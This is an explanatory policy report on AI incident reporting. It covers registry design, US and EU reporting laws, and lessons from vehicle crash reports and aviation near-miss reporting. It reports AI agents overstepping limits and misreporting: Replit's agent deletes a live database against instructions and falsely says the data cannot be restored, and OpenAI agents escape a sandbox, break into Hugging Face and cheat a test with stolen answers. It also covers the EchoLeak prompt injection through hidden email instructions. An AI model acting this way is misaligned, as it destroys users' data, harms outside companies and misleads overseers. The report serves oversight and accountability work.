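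The designs also differ on when to name a cause. The OECD and CSET collect detailed categories from the start. The European Commission requires only a likely cause at first and leaves the definite one to a final report. The Commission's approach is more realistic, because the first person to report an event seldom has the evidence to explain it. But an early suspicion is useful to other companies that run the same system. A record can include both the reporter's suspicion and the investigator's finding if it keeps them in separate, dated fields. One classification in the AI Incident Database similarly marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential".

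Broad categories can hide the details needed to prevent a repeat. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses two crashes that involved the same self-driving vehicle and caused similar harm. Unexpected braking triggered one, and a misread stop sign triggered the other. A registry could easily file both as collisions with the same technical cause, although they would need different fixes.

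### Safeguards, response and related events

Of the four designs, only CSET's has a field for the safeguards in place before an incident. Without one, a registry can show that a kind of failure keeps happening but not which safeguards keep failing to prevent it. Registries should also record safeguards that worked. If a spending limit stopped an agent from emptying a customer's account, other companies would want to know that the limit worked.

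The response field should include dates, so that readers can compare how quickly companies acted. Sidhu and colleagues propose that the registry give each incident a number, which the reporter then uses in later reports on the same event, so that a company's updates are not counted as new incidents. They acknowledge that this doesn't settle how to count a fault that harms many people in separate conversations with the same chatbot. The database's variants are a practical answer, because readers can count the original failures, the total cases, or both.

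### What AI agents add

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of an AI agent's failure into three groups. System factors include the model's training, its scaffolding (the software that connects the model to its tools) and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Contextual factors include the user's request, the tools available and the information the agent found. "Cognitive errors" are visible mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. The researchers stress that this term does not imply a humanlike mind.

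To tell these causes apart, an investigator needs four kinds of information that the older designs mostly lack:

- **Instructions.** These include the system prompt and everything the user told the agent.
- **Activity logs.** These show, with times, what went into and came out of the model and each part of the scaffolding, including any reasoning the model wrote down.
- **Tools and permissions.** The record should list each tool's version, what it allowed the agent to do, and how the agent gained access to it.
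- **Changes.** A history of updates to the model and the scaffolding can show whether a recent change introduced the fault.

An incident record should include the system prompt as well as the model's version, because the instructions can matter more than the model. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations after somebody changed its system prompt. A record that gave only the model's version could have been the same before and after the change.

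An incident record needs a separate entry for permissions because the OECD's autonomy field records how far a person supervises the system, but not what the system can access. One researcher gave an agent access to his computer for a simple connection task, and the agent went on to make changes that left the machine unusable. The most useful detail for anyone using a similar agent is what access this one had.

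Much of this information is too sensitive or bulky for an ordinary report. Ezell and colleagues propose that the report include a redacted log, the exact version of the system and a basic description of its tools. The developer would keep the full logs and training records for investigators, along with details of each tool's state before, during and after the event, such as the contents of a shopping basket.

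This works only if the developer still has the logs when someone asks for them. In 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Investigators might therefore have little to examine if an incident came to light in the sixth week. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where agents make purchases or help with financial decisions. That would help investigators but would also mean storing more of customers' private data, including data from the great majority of tasks, in which nothing goes wrong.

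### Incident reports and flaw reports

An incident report describes something that happened, while a flaw report describes a weakness that could cause harm, whether or not it already has. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. The form covers the system and its version, the unwanted behaviour, the policy it breaks and the information needed to reproduce it. If the flaw has already done harm, the reporter adds details of the event.

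A flaw report should usually go first to the developer, in confidence, because publishing it immediately could help attackers. An incident report also has to reach people outside the developer, who may need to warn others or judge the developer's conduct.

EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw of June 2025, belongs in a flaw report because it had no known victim. A useful report would include how an email could carry hidden instructions, which versions were vulnerable and whether Microsoft's repair worked. Ezell and colleagues found that the public notices left out much of what a flaw report needs. Readers cannot tell from them whether Copilot mistook the hidden instructions for the user's own, or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway.

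If an attacker had later used EchoLeak to steal a company's files, the theft would have needed an incident report linked to the flaw. The report could have cited the number EchoLeak already had in the CVE catalogue. Separate records for flaws and incidents would also let a registry count one flaw and, say, 40 thefts, instead of 41 similar-looking entries.

### Public and restricted fields

A shared incident record can have a public part, from which customers and researchers can learn, and a confidential part for officials. If the registry published everything, it would soon receive fewer reports because employees would fear for their jobs. It would also expose victims' private information and give attackers instructions.

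| Field | Public part | Restricted part | When to release the restricted part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Role, such as user or employee | Name and contact details | Only if the reporter agrees |
| People harmed | Number, broad group, type of harm | Names, medical and financial details | Only if they agree |
| System | Product, version, developer, deployer | System prompt, scaffolding, design documents | When the registry rejects the claim of secrecy or it lapses |
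| Events | Timeline in plain words | Full logs, prompts and written reasoning | Redacted extracts after the investigation |
| Weakness | General type | Steps to reproduce it | After users have had time to install a repair |
| Safeguards | Which ones failed or held | Exact settings and detection rules | When they no longer help attackers |
| Cause | Suspected factors and degree of confidence | Evidence for each factor | With the final finding |

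Existing designs contain parts of this arrangement. Agarwal and Nene keep four fields about the submitter out of public view. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats reporters' anonymity as one of seven basic choices in designing such a system. The OECD's form has an optional field for the steps to reproduce an incident. These steps help engineers but are dangerous in a public database if the weakness has not been fixed.

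Removing names does not always protect people. Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from data that an organisation has tried to anonymise. A public entry about a rare illness in a small town could identify the patient, so an editor may have to give the region instead of the town.

Trade secrets are harder to judge, because the company that claims secrecy may also be at fault. A system prompt, for example, may have commercial value but may also have caused the incident. The registry should see the material and decide such claims itself. It could also add the label "withheld" to the three that Sidhu and colleagues propose ("known", "estimated" and "unknown"), so that readers can tell which missing facts are being kept secret.

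Restricting access to incident records creates an accountability problem. Ezell and colleagues note that the few officials allowed to see the evidence may lack the skill to analyse it, and that outsiders could not check the officials' conclusions. They suggest releasing part of the data or publishing regular reports on trends. Trend reports protect secrets better, but partial release is more useful for accountability because it lets outsiders test a conclusion about a particular company.

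### A completed record

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database. The incident is in the AI Incident Database and is unusually well documented. The user, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, posted about it as it happened, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly. Their accounts provide much of what an incident record needs, but not some of the most important entries.

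| Field | What public sources show | What they leave blank |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and dates | Coding agent deletes live database, mid-July 2025 | Exact times of the deletion and its discovery |
| System and version | Replit's coding agent | Exact version of the agent and its underlying model |
| Developer and deployer | Replit built the agent and ran the service | Confirmed developer of the underlying model |
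| Context of use | Lemkin was building a business application through written requests | – |
| Instructions | Make no more changes without permission | System prompt and full conversation |
| Tools and permissions | The agent could change the live database | Full list of tools and permissions |
| What happened | The agent deleted the data, then wrongly stated that he could not restore it | Full sequence of commands |
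| Harm | Temporary loss of records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies | Cost and working time lost |
| Severity | "Incident" on the OECD's scale, since he recovered the data | Any official rating |
| Suspected cause | No enforced separation between test and live data | Why the agent acted against its instructions |
| Safeguards | The instruction to stop failed; restoring an earlier version worked | Whether any monitor raised an alert |
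| Response | Apology, offer of a refund, promise of an internal review, automatic separation of test and live data | Independent test of the repair |
| Evidence | Lemkin's posts and screenshots | Activity logs and history of changes |
| Similar events | Other agents have run destructive commands without an attacker | Number of other Replit customers affected |

In the screenshots, the agent says it "panicked" on seeing empty results from the database. This explanation does not belong in the cause field as a finding, because the agent wrote it afterwards, in reply to questions, and its statement that Lemkin could not restore the data was false. Ezell and colleagues caution that even the reasoning a model writes before it acts does not always match the process behind its actions.

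The activity logs might show why the agent ran the command despite the instruction to stop. The instruction may have dropped out of the model's context, which would be a failure of observation, or it may still have been there, which would be a failure of understanding or decision-making. Separating test data from live data protects customers' databases in either case, but only the second explanation would give Replit's customers reason to expect the agent to override instructions in its context during tasks that don't involve databases.

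## Legal duties to report incidents

Replit's chief executive voluntarily answered questions about the deleted database. No AI law in force at the time required a company to report such an event. The reporting duties that governments have created since then apply only to some developers and some kinds of failure, and would not have covered Replit's case.

### The parts of a reporting duty

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim set out seven choices that anyone designing a reporting system has to make. They then examined nine existing systems in safety-critical industries. The choices are:

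- the policy goal, such as learning from failures or catching companies that break the law;
- who submits reports and who receives them;
- which types of incident the system covers;
- how far a risk must have materialised, from a hazard or near miss to actual harm;
- whether reporting is compulsory, and how the state enforces it;
- whether reporters can stay anonymous;
- what happens after a report arrives.

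The purpose of a reporting system limits its other design choices. Companies will hesitate to report near misses to an agency that can fine them, so a system meant for learning may need to send reports to a body that cannot issue fines. A system meant to catch offenders needs penalties and a definition of reportable incidents that is clear enough for a court to apply.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) states that timely reports would inform public authorities about "ongoing and emerging risks". Three of the law's four reporting triggers fit poorly with that early-warning goal because they require somebody to have suffered harm already.

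### What the laws require

California's duty took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and negotiated amendments that went to the legislature in January, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The RAISE Act and the Illinois law both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

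The European Union's AI Act contains two duties to report incidents. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which include the most capable ones. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed and Meta refused to sign, explains how developers can comply with Article 55. The first major amendment to the Act was in force by early August 2026, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) noted. It postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, so Article 73 applies to almost nothing until those rules take effect.

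| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Article 73 | EU Article 55 and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027 | In practice, from December 2027 | Since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of models with systemic risk |
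| Trigger | Four "critical safety incidents" | Same four | Same four | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | Same harms; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | National market surveillance authority | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
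| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same | No separate deadline | No separate deadline |
| What the public sees | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Yearly anonymised summary from 2028 | Yearly anonymised summary from 2029 | No routine publication of reports | No routine publication of reports |
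| Maximum penalty for not reporting | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million for a first violation | Set by each member state | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The three American states define a critical safety incident in the same words, as a comparison with New York State Senate's *§ 1420. Definitions* (2026) and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* shows. Any one of these events qualifies:

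- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and does harm. Such a risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
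- A developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such deception.

The deadlines differ in length and in when they start. California counts 15 days from "discovering" the incident, so a company that sees odd logs and confirms the cause 11 days later could argue that the 15 days began only when it confirmed the cause. New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) starts the 72 hours when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois also uses reasonable belief. Under that wording, a company gains less by leaving its investigation unfinished.

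In all three states the duty falls on every frontier developer, but the civil penalties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A small start-up that trains a frontier model and hides an incident therefore breaks the law but faces no fine under these provisions. For a company just above the threshold, California's maximum of $1 million is about 0.2% of revenue. New York allows up to $3 million for each violation after the first, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, and an earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill had the same figure.

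All three states exempt the reports from public-records requests and publish only combined figures. This protects trade secrets, but if only four companies file reports in a year, customers will learn very little about any of them from an anonymised total.

### How California receives and sorts reports

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) takes reports through an online portal run by its California Cybersecurity Integration Center. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, developers and members of the public can use the portal to confidentially file reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of a developer's own assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Large developers must send these summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

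An incident report need only include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The office must review every report from a developer and may review those from the public. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

The law takes a rough first step toward sorting incidents by urgency. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. That authority need not be the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), so the office could learn of the most urgent cases days after the other authority does. For other incidents, Cal OES's public page explains how to file a report but gives no criteria for deciding which report staff should read first or when they should call in outside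 experts.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November 2026, identified this sorting, or triage, as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. They also want the state to make sure companies report enough information about serious incidents. An official who receives one paragraph about a model that "circumvented monitoring" can't tell whether the model skipped a log entry or copied itself to another computer, and so can't rank the report sensibly.

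*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists what an official would need to know about a case like the Hugging Face breach, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the model had, how long the company took to notice, and whether similar events had happened before. California's four entries would cover almost none of this. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to write more detailed rules and to investigate when a first report lacks detail.

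Hiring specialists may help the Office of Emergency Services, where Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, now works. But a specialist can only follow up on what a company has told the state, and SB 53's reporting provisions do not expressly authorize the office to demand logs or question engineers.

California has not yet published a count of the reports it has received. The first official figures are due in a yearly summary that the office must produce from January 2027. Until then, nobody outside government can tell whether the portal received no reports in its first year or dozens. The summary may also leave out anything that would compromise a company's trade secrets or security.

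### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment around 9 July 2026 and were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without saying whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that they were its own. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call the attack the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved company's systems from start to finish without human direction.

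Of the laws in the table, only SB 53 and Article 55 applied in July. Pho reported that California officials decided the breach did not meet SB 53's threshold. The breach clearly did not meet three of the four triggers, since nobody died or was injured and the losses were far below $1 billion. It is less clear whether it met the fourth, which concerns deception.

Arnold and Llerena consider each element of that trigger. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But public accounts don't show whether they tried to hide this from OpenAI, and without concealment a court might not call it deception. The exception for tests probably does not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to elicit deception. The hardest element to satisfy is materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think an event with limited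 financial damage and no injuries falls far short of the mass harm in the definition.

The case for reporting is stronger on this last point than they allow. The definition of catastrophic risk includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control, and the agents did both. An event that does little damage can still show that a disaster has become more likely. Still, a developer's lawyer could reasonably have advised against filing a report, and officials read the law the same way.

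KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a simpler explanation: the law covers only death, injury and catastrophe, and expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. This account omits the deception trigger and makes the exclusion sound wider than it is, so a company relying on it might wrongly conclude that it never has to report anything that happens during testing.

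The next table shows how each duty applies to the breach. It counts deadlines from 21 July, the latest date on which OpenAI could have learned of it. It includes data-protection law because that duty falls on a different company.

| Duty | Did it apply in July 2026? | Did the breach meet the trigger? | Who would report, and by when? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Probably not; the state said no | OpenAI, by 5 August |
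| New York RAISE Act | No | Same doubtful trigger | OpenAI, by 24 July, had it applied |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Same doubtful trigger | OpenAI, by 24 July, had it applied |
| EU Article 73 | No | No, since this was not a high-risk system | Nobody |
| EU Article 55 and Code | Yes, though fines could not begin until August | Arguable | OpenAI, by 26 July under the Code's five-day limit |
| EU and UK data-protection law | Yes, for personal data that it covers | Only if the breach affected personal data | Hugging Face, generally within 72 hours of becoming aware |

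HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that data-protection law applies even when no human carried out the attack, because a breach is defined by a failure of security. KQED reported in July that it was still unclear whether the agents had taken customer or partner data. If they had, Hugging Face would have had to tell a regulator what it had lost, but it could not have explained why another company's test had gone wrong. At first, it did not even know which company was involved.

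OpenAI announced the incident before any of the deadlines in the table that would have applied to it. The company also spoke to law enforcement and other authorities, according to a spokesperson quoted by Bloomberg and cited by KQED. A legal duty would therefore have done little to speed up disclosure in this case. It mattered more that, without one, OpenAI chose what to include. The absence of a duty also matters more for companies that disclose nothing. When KQED published its story, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, and outsiders could not tell whether the others had had no failures or had not disclosed them.

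### Near misses and internal testing

The state definitions leave wide gaps below their thresholds. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the theft trigger would not apply. If an agent escaped its developer's control and stole $900 million, the loss would be below the $1 billion threshold, and the loss-of-control trigger would not apply because it counts only death and bodily injury. The developer would have to report either event only if that event also met the deception trigger or if harm followed.

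SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers contains a second, slightly broader definition, which also covers theft that results in damage to property. This definition only helps decide which employees are protected, and doesn't widen the developer's duty to report.

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when no harm results. More generally, they want the duty to report to depend on whether an event would change officials' understanding of the risk, for instance because it was unexpected or revealed a security failure. They point out that a law limited to disasters mostly produces reports of events the public would hear about anyway.

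Agents often cheat in METR's tests, and developers run far more tests than METR does. If a broad trigger required an urgent report for each case, officials might miss a report about an agent that had reached the internet. Companies could also test less to avoid finding incidents they would have to report.

Arnold and Llerena propose matching the reporting effort to the severity of the event. A company would send a short notice of a serious event at once and a full account after bringing it under control. It would cover lesser events in regular, combined reports. They also propose minimum standards for risk assessments, so that a company could not avoid reporting by doing careless ones. Separating serious from lesser events is sound, but somebody would still have to decide which near misses are serious, and a developer will usually know more about that than the agency.

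Article 2 of the EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market. Lawyers disagree about whether this exemption covers internal tests like OpenAI's. On the narrower reading of the Act, OpenAI owed the AI Office no report, however far the model got, because it was testing an unreleased model in a private environment.

The wider reading relies on Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale or use. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also say that a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run and includes the developer's later work on it. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack alongside the unreleased model. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in Europe by then, an exemption for work before a model reaches the market fits Sol poorly. The exemption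 more plausibly covers the unreleased model, especially if that model came from a separate training run.

The breach might also fall outside the Act's reporting duty, because the Act's definition of a serious incident has no category for cyberattacks. It would have to count as serious harm to property or as a violation of fundamental-rights law, perhaps through exposed personal data. The Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches fits this case much better, but the Code is voluntary and can't widen the Act's definition. A company that refused to sign the Code could argue both that the breach doesn't meet the definition and that the exemption applies.

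The exemption has a legitimate purpose, which is to let universities and start-ups experiment without complying with rules written for products. That justification is weaker when a frontier model reaches another company's servers during a test. Developers also usually have stronger models in testing than on sale, so a broad exemption would leave regulators less informed about the models most relevant to future risk.

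### Crash reports from automated vehicles

American regulators have more experience with automated driving. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered more than 100 companies to report certain crashes. The resulting registry, which NHTSA created under its existing powers, is the longest-running federal registry to which companies must report AI failures.

The order covers both driverless systems and driver-assistance systems that can steer and control speed while a person supervises. A crash can qualify if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so the company does not have to decide whether the system caused the crash. This makes the trigger much easier to apply than one such as loss of control "causing" injury, because companies can quickly check a time in a log but might argue about the cause for years.

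Under the original rules, companies had one day to report a crash involving a death, a trip to hospital, an air-bag deployment, a towed vehicle, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. They had to file a fuller report ten days after learning of the crash. They reported other crashes of driverless vehicles monthly. NHTSA publishes the reports as spreadsheets, but companies can ask it to withhold their written account of the crash, the software version and the conditions they designed the system for.

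In roughly the first ten months of reporting, NHTSA received reports of 392 crashes with driver assistance and 130 with driverless systems. The total has since run into the thousands. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 driver-assistance crashes, or about 70%, but this doesn't show that its cars were the most dangerous. Tesla had a very large number of equipped cars on the road, and those cars sent it crash data automatically, while some rivals often learned of a crash only if a customer complained. The reports also omit miles driven, so calculating crash rates requires other data.

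NHTSA can use individual reports to spot patterns and open defect investigations. AI incident reports will probably be most useful in the same way at first. A regulator that sees similar escapes by AI systems at three developers can investigate what they have in common long before it can estimate how often escapes happen.

NHTSA loosened the order in 2025. Since June 2025, companies have had five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle was towed, and they have to report minor crashes of driverless vehicles only if property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. The changes removed a lot of paperwork about minor crashes, and the longer deadline may make reports more accurate. But the numbers of reports from before and after the change are not directly comparable. If the number falls, researchers have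 to work out how much of the fall comes from safer driving and how much from the new thresholds.

### Cruise's incomplete report

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA on time, but both its initial report and its ten-day report left out the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to review the episode found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Cruise's staff had planned to show officials the video and rely on it to inform them, but in several meetings a poor internet connection interrupted it, and the staff did not describe what the officials might have missed.

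California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and to accept closer reporting requirements for at least two years. Two months later it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

A deadline and a list of triggers did not ensure that the regulator learned the most important fact. NHTSA could show that Cruise's report was incomplete because the car's cameras had recorded the event and the order required a description of it. An AI agency would similarly need a developer's logs to discover what a summary had omitted. The state AI laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt those made reasonably and in good faith. A developer could defend a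 brief account of a lesser incident more easily than Cruise could defend its report, since the laws require only a short statement and leave amendments optional.

### One federal duty or several

If an incident met the shared state definition in early 2027, a developer would have to notify California, New York and two offices in Illinois. Companies that want one federal duty object to this duplication. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), so developers cannot easily avoid them.

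Duplicate reporting is annoying but probably takes little extra work. The definitions are identical and the required contents nearly so, so a company could write one report to meet the 72-hour deadline and send it everywhere. A better argument for a federal duty is that an emergency office in Illinois is unlikely to have people cleared to assess a model's skill with weapons, and information that stays there may never reach people with that clearance. New York lets its office pass on developers' summaries of risks from internal use as well as incident reports. The sharing provisions in California and Illinois mention only incident reports, which Arnold and Llerena find confusing, since the most capable models are first used internally.

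The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would go further than state laws. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, it would set a 72-hour reporting deadline and use four reporting triggers, three of which don't require harm. Those three would remove the harm requirement that was the main obstacle to covering the Hugging Face breach under SB 53. The bill would also create a public federal register of large frontier developers.

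A single reporting duty is risky because oversight then depends on one recipient. The federal testing centre stopped communicating publicly in 2026, and NHTSA narrowed its national reporting order in 2025 without a vote in Congress. If federal law also cancelled the state duties, no other official would have a right to the reports when the federal agency was weak or unwilling to act.

To reduce duplication, the state laws already let a developer follow a federal reporting standard instead if the state recognises it as at least substantially equivalent. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois sets the strictest test, because the federal rules would also have to match its requirements on risk assessment and independent audits. New York adds the most useful condition, that a developer reporting under federal rules must send the state a copy at the same time. One national form with copies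 to the states would address most of the companies' complaint and let state officials see when a federal agency had not acted on a serious report.

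## Voluntary reports and public incident databases

Reporting laws cover only a small share of AI failures. To learn about the rest, regulators and companies depend on voluntary reports and news coverage.

### Why companies and their staff stay silent

Companies say little partly because they fear that a plaintiff's lawyer will obtain their records, and recent cases have given them more reason to worry. McGregor points to a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar lawsuits awaited the outcome. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, has settled a case over a teenager's suicide, and OpenAI faces a growing number of product liability suits.

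Disclosing incidents can also make a careful company look worse than a careless one. In the summer of 2026, a safety ranking of frontier developers based on the number of containment failures each had disclosed would have put OpenAI and Anthropic last.

A report may also help competitors. Suppose reporting a fault would cost a company $1 million in legal risk and lost business, and would save each of ten rivals $300,000 by warning them of the same fault. The industry would gain $2 million overall, but the company would lose $1 million, so it does not report. If all eleven companies each reported one such fault, each would lose $1 million and save $3 million from the others' reports. A sharing scheme therefore works best if companies must contribute reports to receive them.

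Employees also have reasons not to report, since doing so may break a confidentiality agreement or end their careers. In *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, a memo for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Robusto cites growing concern that leading AI companies prevent current and former staff from speaking out about safety.

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn the lessons into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could make products safer, but it would do little for accountability because outsiders would see neither the incidents nor the reasons for the new requirements.

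### How aviation collects its near misses

NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes a similar problem in American aviation in 1974. On 1 December, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board, after its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots elsewhere.

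The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can punish them, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It soon decided that people would report more freely to another organisation. NASA, which does aviation research but has no power over pilots, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) with FAA funding since April 1976.

Anyone can file a report. Of the 8,846 that NASA received in February 2026, airline and air-taxi pilots sent 53%. Private and other general aviation pilots sent 1,418, flight attendants 1,302, controllers 266 and mechanics 260. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains what happens next:

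1. Two analysts read each report within five working days and decide how urgent it is. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics.
2. If the report describes a continuing hazard, they can send an alert, without names, to whoever is able to fix it.
3. They combine reports about the same event and may telephone the reporter with questions.
4. NASA removes everything that could identify the people involved. It cuts off the strip with the reporter's name and returns it, stamped with the date, as proof of filing.
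5. NASA destroys the original and puts a coded version of selected reports in a public database. Fewer than 20% of reports get that far, according to FAA's *Business Rules*.

NASA does not remove names from reports of crimes or accidents. It sends crime reports to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA.

The stamped strip is valuable because it can save a pilot from a penalty. The FAA may not use an ASRS report to punish anyone, but it may learn of the same violation from another source, such as radar. It can then still make a finding against the pilot. Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), however, it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if:

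- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has made no finding of violation against the pilot in the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

This protection does not cover deliberate violations, and a pilot who escapes a penalty this year may face one for another slip next year, because the first finding still counts. Even so, the pilots' association AOPA notes in *NASA ASRS Reports* that pilots often file to qualify for the waiver.

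Pilots get more than the waiver in return for reporting. NASA publishes a monthly newsletter, *Callback*, with extracts from reports and lessons from them, and anyone can search the database. By April 2026 NASA had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts. NASA cannot order anyone to fix a problem, but some recipients of its alerts do. After a 2023 alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, an airport representative promised to enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway. In another case that year, the FAA found that two of its charts showed a holding pattern differently and arranged a correction.

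NASA also says the system played a large part in creating the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical phases of flight. NASA admits that nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented. Aviation adopted many other safety measures over the same 50 years, so the fall in crashes does not show how much ASRS achieved. The small repairs are better evidence because each one resulted from a particular report.

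### What AI could copy

Much of this system would transfer to AI. A government could give the work to a body that cannot fine anyone, staff it with people who have built AI systems, and have them remove names from reports and send warnings. Robusto proposes a voluntary hub of this kind at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is not a regulator. Reporters could choose to reveal their identity only to the hub's staff.

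The FAA's penalty waiver is much harder to copy. Pilots value it because the FAA can suspend their licences, but AI engineers are not licensed. A state could waive fines for companies instead, but California's maximum fine for failing to report is $1 million, which is small compared with what a company might lose in court. The FAA's waiver does not protect anyone from private lawsuits. To give companies a comparable incentive, legislators would have to stop plaintiffs from using the reports as evidence. If the law protected only the report, victims could still use the company's logs and emails to make their case.

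Anonymity would also be weaker at frontier developers. Thousands of pilots might have written a report about a misheard instruction, but only a few companies train frontier models, so a detailed account of a strange training failure could identify the company and perhaps the team. A confidential scheme might therefore work better for the far larger number of businesses that use AI agents, because a report of an agent deleting a database, for example, would be harder to trace to one company.

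Pilots from rival airlines also use the same runways and charts, so a warning from one is useful to all. *Why We Need to Know More* (Turri and Dzombak, 2022) argues that AI failures have tended to be specific to one system and its setting, whereas failures in older industries often come from a faulty part that many systems share. This argument has weakened since 2022 because many products now run on the same few models. A report that one model ignores stop commands would matter to every business that has built an agent on it, even if rival developers learned little from it about their own models.

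### Existing channels for AI

In October 2024 MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, opened an incident-sharing scheme. Organisations submit accounts of attacks on AI systems and can receive anonymised accounts from others. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which created the classified review of new models, also provides for a cybersecurity clearinghouse.

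Little is publicly known about how much companies use these schemes. Secrecy helps stop attackers from exploiting a flaw before the other members repair it. But it also prevents outsiders from judging whether a scheme is active, and it leaves a member that ignores a warning accountable only to the other members.

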